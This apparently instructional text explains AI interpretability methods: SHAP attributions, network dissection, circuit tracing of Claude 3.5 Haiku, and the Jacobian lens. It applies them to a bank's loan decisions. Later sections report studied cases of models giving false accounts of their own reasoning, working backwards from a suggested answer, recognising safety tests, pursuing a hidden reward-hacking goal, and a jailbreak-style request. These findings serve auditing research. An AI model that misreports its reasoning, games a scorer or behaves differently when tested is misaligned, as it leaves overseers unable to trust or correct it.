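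Their argument shows that banks have a motive and an opportunity to pick convenient explanations, but not that they do. An honest bank also has to choose a method and a reference group, and may use the software's defaults. The conclusion is too broad for counterfactuals, because an auditor with access to the model can check one by running the model once. A bank could reduce suspicion by writing down its method and reference group before it scores anyone. It then couldn't pick the most convenient explanation for each applicant, though it could still pick a method and reference group that are convenient overall.

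### The reply to the critics

Munn and Pitman note that some researchers consider explanation techniques "fundamentally broken". They call this research very promising, but suggest it may be better seen as a study of how vulnerable the techniques are to deliberate attack, or how badly they work outside the conditions they were designed for. They refer readers to their seventh chapter for more.

The reply is a fair answer to some of the criticism. Researchers have built models specifically to fool LIME and SHAP, but a data scientist debugging her own model has little reason to worry about that. Asking what a single pixel does is also an unusual use of a saliency map. However, Krishna and colleagues found disagreements between standard methods on common datasets, using ordinary models that were not built to fool them.

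The reply works even less well against the impossibility theorem, which Munn and Pitman couldn't have had in mind because it appeared about two months after their book. The theorem concerns ordinary networks and ordinary questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that involved no attack and no unusual use of Shapley values. The researchers took values close to zero as a sign that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the results.

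For the two loan models, −35 and −25 are the right Shapley values, and a defender could say that SHAP was designed only to divide up a prediction and does this perfectly. But that intended use would not include telling an applicant what to change. It also would not include finding out whether a model relies on pen marks, which is the example Munn and Pitman use to introduce the subject.

The critics' theorem is limited to conclusions drawn from an attribution alone. The X-ray team also knew how its model had failed in hospitals, and it tested its idea by training another model. Even without guarantees, an attribution map can save months of work if it helps people decide where to look and they check what they find.

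Munn and Pitman's advice to be cautious with explanations of high-risk systems is therefore sound, and it applies to some of the book's own examples, since the same chapter includes detecting disease and deciding on home loans. For the bank, caution could mean testing every reason on the model before putting it in a letter, which would take only two extra runs with model A.

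## How do researchers find out what a model computes internally?

A data scientist who changes an applicant's debt and reruns the model learns whether debt matters, but not what the network does with it. To learn that, she has to examine the numbers the network computes between input and output. Thampi covers these numbers in two chapters of *Interpretable AI* (Manning), in a part called "Interpreting model representations". He opens the first, *Understanding layers and units*, by explaining that the techniques from earlier in the book, such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, worked by reducing a model's complexity, and then turns to the network's own layers.

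### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method that Thampi teaches in this chapter. It applies to networks that process images. Each layer of such a network contains units, which work as small pattern detectors: a unit scans the image and produces a number, its activation, for each location. The method labels the units in three steps:

1. Collect images with labels for what they show. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one, called Broden, which covers more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.
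2. Run all the images through the network and mark the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%.
3. Compare the marked area with the labelled area for each concept, and give the unit the label that fits best.

The fit score is the area that is both marked and labelled, divided by the area that is marked, labelled or both. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 900, and the two overlap on 100. Together they cover 1,800 pixels, so the score is 100 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.06. Bau and colleagues count any unit that scores above 0.04 as a detector, so this one would be a lamp detector even though 90% of what it marked was something else. They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank.

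They also asked people whether the labels described what the units had marked. In the top layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the bottom layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people had already found easy to describe.

Even a perfect label for a unit would not show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a network sorts photographs into bedrooms, kitchens and so on, and one unit matches lamps. If the later layers give that unit's activation almost no weight, the network detects lamps but doesn't rely on them. The score doesn't measure this because it compares the unit with the picture, not with the network's answer. A researcher could test whether the network relies on the unit by setting it to zero and checking whether the network still recognises bedrooms.

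A network can also use a concept that no single unit matches, as one of the paper's experiments shows. Bau and colleagues took a layer with 256 units and replaced each unit with a random blend of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the blending exactly, so the altered network gives the same answers as the original. If the original used lamps to recognise bedrooms, the altered network does too, though perhaps no unit in it matches lamps any more.

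Bau and colleagues reasonably conclude that the labels reflect something special about the units the network learned, since random blends did much worse. On the project's website, MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where they worked, calls the interpretable units "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque. Thampi's chapter also includes a section on the method's limitations.

His next chapter deals with text. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, and Thampi uses two techniques, PCA and t-SNE, to plot these lists in two dimensions, where similar words should appear close together. He includes a section on validating the plots. These plots have the same limit as a unit's label. If "good" and "excellent" appear side by side, the network has represented them similarly, but a researcher would still have to alter those numbers to learn whether the similarity affects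 how the network judges a film review.

### From a match to a mechanism

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers pick a behaviour, propose internal steps that could produce it, locate those steps in the network, change them, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Researchers need to choose a behaviour narrow enough that anyone can tell when it has changed. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) describe an example in which GPT-2, an early language model, is given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any number above 32. The researcher draws the network as a graph of connected components, overwrites the activation of one component, runs the model again and compares the outputs. If little has changed, she removes that component from the graph. The remaining components are her candidate for the mechanism.

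Replacing an activation with zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the output may change simply because the network is damaged. Replacing it with a value recorded from a similar sentence, such as one about a war that began in 1701, is a fairer test. If the model then predicts 1705 as a possible end year, the component probably carried information about the starting year.

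Locating the steps is harder in larger models because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this problem by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. Its units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing each, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". (In the handbooks, "feature" means an input to the model.) The researchers then substitute these features for the original neurons to build a replacement model that is easier to read, and trace how the features influenced one another on the way to an answer.

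In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a replacement with 30 million features to apply this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The trace contained both a path through Texas and direct links from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model did both.

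The trace describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step path, because a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would not be expected to name the capital of California.

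The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results. But they had more freedom in choosing where to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

### How the model added 36 and 59

The same researchers gave the model the problem 36 + 59, which it answered correctly. Their trace showed two calculations running side by side:

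- One worked with rough sizes. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" led to a feature for "a sum near 92".
- The other worked only with the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to one for "a sum ending in 5".

Neither is enough alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed no sign of it. The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation that included their question and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

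The model's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it uses, and the researchers think this is because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its own method of adding during training, without anyone describing that method. Its explanation would help a child learn addition, because it is clear and the method it describes works, but it is a false account of what the model computed.

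Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by suppressing groups of features and recording what happened.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit calculation weakened, the rough one stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The same two effects, but the model answered 91 |
| Rough sizes of the two numbers | The rough calculation weakened, and the last-digit one was unaffected |
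| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | The likely answers spread over a wider range |

The best evidence against the model's own explanation, that it carried the 1, is that its rough sum hardly changed when researchers disturbed the last digits. Carrying the 1 requires adding the last digits before finishing the tens.

The answers themselves are less conclusive, because the simplest explanation of one doesn't fit the other. If the model answered 98 because, without the 6, it added 9 to 9 and got a number ending in 8, then removing the 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92. It answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise taking such readings "with a grain of salt". The experiments show that the two calculations are largely separate, but not exactly how the model picks a digit once one of them is disrupted.

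Lindsey and colleagues also tested the feature for adding 6 and 9 on a text that isn't obviously about arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict that year, 1995, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They had correctly predicted how a feature found in one setting would affect the output in another, which the story about carrying the 1 could not have helped them do.

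### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement had an average error of 21.7% in reproducing the activity it was trained to imitate. Ameisen and colleagues tested a smaller language model and found that its best replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original for 50% of prompts, excluding easy ones that the original got right with high confidence. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. In one case, a request for malicious software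 disguised by scrambled capitals and misspellings, the terms accounted for almost everything at the start of the trace.

The method also leaves out how the model's attention mechanism selects which earlier words to draw on. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The trace showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked option B as correct, but it omitted the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

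People can also mislabel what they find. The researchers at first thought, from examples of ordinary text, that the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature that seems to represent, say, an untrustworthy borrower can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of cases to test.

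Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can often spot the key steps in a trace within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 100 to 200 hours, not counting validation, and would yield about 25 useful results if their success rate held. Training the replacement model takes additional work, although other people can now reuse existing ones. The documentation of an open-source tool, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, includes a tutorial that repeats some of the findings on small public models and runs on free hardware from Google.

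### More modest aims

Because of these limits, researchers have argued for using the methods in ways that don't require a complete account of the model. Lindsey and colleagues hope that tracing will eventually help to audit models for deception or hidden goals, but they warn against exaggerating how ready it is. They say that if an audit with their current tools found nothing wrong, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because the tools would probably have missed the relevant computation. Finding a problem is more informative, because researchers can confirm it with an intervention.

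They also recommend simpler tools for anyone who already has a specific hypothesis, such as a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A probe takes much less work than a full trace, but like network dissection it shows only that the information is present, so researchers must follow it with an intervention. The argument for a full trace is that guessing the right hypothesis is often the hardest step. This is a bigger problem for a large language model than for a bank's credit model, where the data scientist already has a list of inputs and a good idea of which ones to worry about.

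Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since repeated and extended the tracing work. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath present it as one of a wider range of methods and compare the whole field to biology. The comparison suggests a sensible standard, which is to establish what one part of a model does without first understanding the whole, as biologists do when they disable a gene to learn its function.

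A recent method from Anthropic gives up a step-by-step trace in exchange for a quick reading. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate

*J* = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)

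over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's current activations by *J* and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out what a state generally disposes the model to say, not how the model happens to use it in one sentence.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the request or the answer. For another model, which researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

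Researchers also tested these readings with interventions. When they suppressed the kind of internal state that the lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lists contained the words "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When researchers removed those states, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. An auditor could use this result without knowing how the model had recognised the test.

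In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. They also compare the internal states it reads to the information that people are consciously aware of, a more contentious claim that an auditor doesn't need to accept. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists whose theory inspired much of the work. Their comments are useful but don't replace independent replication. Neuronpedia carries readings from open models, so other researchers can examine the method without access to Anthropic's models.

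### The two practices side by side

| | Explaining a model to someone | Finding out what it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did I get this result, and what can I do about it? | Which internal steps produced this output? |
| Evidence | Attributions, counterfactuals and the record of the decision | Changes to the model's internal activations, and whether their effects match a prediction |
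| Audience | Applicants, customers, managers and regulators | Researchers, engineers and validators |
| Cost | Often seconds of computing per case, plus the work of writing and checking the text | For language models, a replacement model, then hours of skilled work per prompt |
| Test of success | The recipient can use it, and it meets any legal duty | It correctly predicts the effect of an intervention nobody has tried yet |

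The entries in the right-hand column come from language models. A credit network with a few dozen inputs is far smaller, and a data scientist could test every unit in one of its layers in an afternoon. But she can also learn a lot about such a network by changing its inputs, which settled the question about the two loan models with identical SHAP values.

### What could an applicant or a regulator use?

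Suppose the data scientist looks inside the bank's network and finds a unit that responds to applicants who haven't been in their job long and live in certain postcodes. When the data scientist sets the unit to its typical value, the refused woman's predicted risk falls from 30% to 19%, just below the bank's limit. The unit affected the decision, but the woman can't use this finding yet because she can't change a unit inside the network.

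To turn the finding into a reason, the data scientist has to trace the unit back to the woman's own data by changing her job history and postcode, separately and then together, and running the whole model each time. If only the postcode changes the result, the letter should cite the postcode. The evidence for the letter then comes from the inputs. The internal finding mainly helped by suggesting which inputs to test together, which could still save the data scientist from testing every possible pair.

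In the United States, that would be enough for the letter, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons but no account of how the model works. In the European Union, the bank has to explain the procedure it actually applied, so the intermediate step might be worth including. The bank could say that the model combines time in a job with postcode, and that this raised the woman's predicted risk. It should not say that the model thought she was likely to move away, even if the data scientist calls the unit "likely to move". That label is the data scientist's interpretation, and if it is wrong, the bank will have given a false reason even though the finding itself was sound.

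A bank that uses a language model to assess written applications could ask the model for its reasons and get fluent text within seconds, but the addition example shows how little that text may have to do with the computation. In a worse case, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a calculation it couldn't do internally and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model's written steps led to 4, but the trace and follow-up experiments showed that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards. If a loan officer told a model that an application looked weak and then asked for an assessment, the model might produce its reasons in the same way.

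Regulators and the bank's own validators could use internal findings more directly, because they want to know how the model behaves across many cases and have the expertise to question the evidence. They would need a different kind of translation, from diagrams of features into numerical claims. Lindsey and colleagues' study of a model with a hidden goal offers a possible example. Other researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system, which favoured, among other things, poems followed by extra verses about the poem itself. Suppressing the internal features for the scoring system's flaws cut the probability that the model would begin such verses from about 48% to about 12%.

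A validator could check that claim by repeating the intervention. She should also ask how many prompts the bank tried, how much of the computation its method missed, and whether suppressing unrelated features had a similar effect. In this case the researchers knew what they were looking for, but a validator usually doesn't. She should choose the applications herself and ask the bank to report failures too, because a bank could pick convenient traces just as it could pick convenient attributions.
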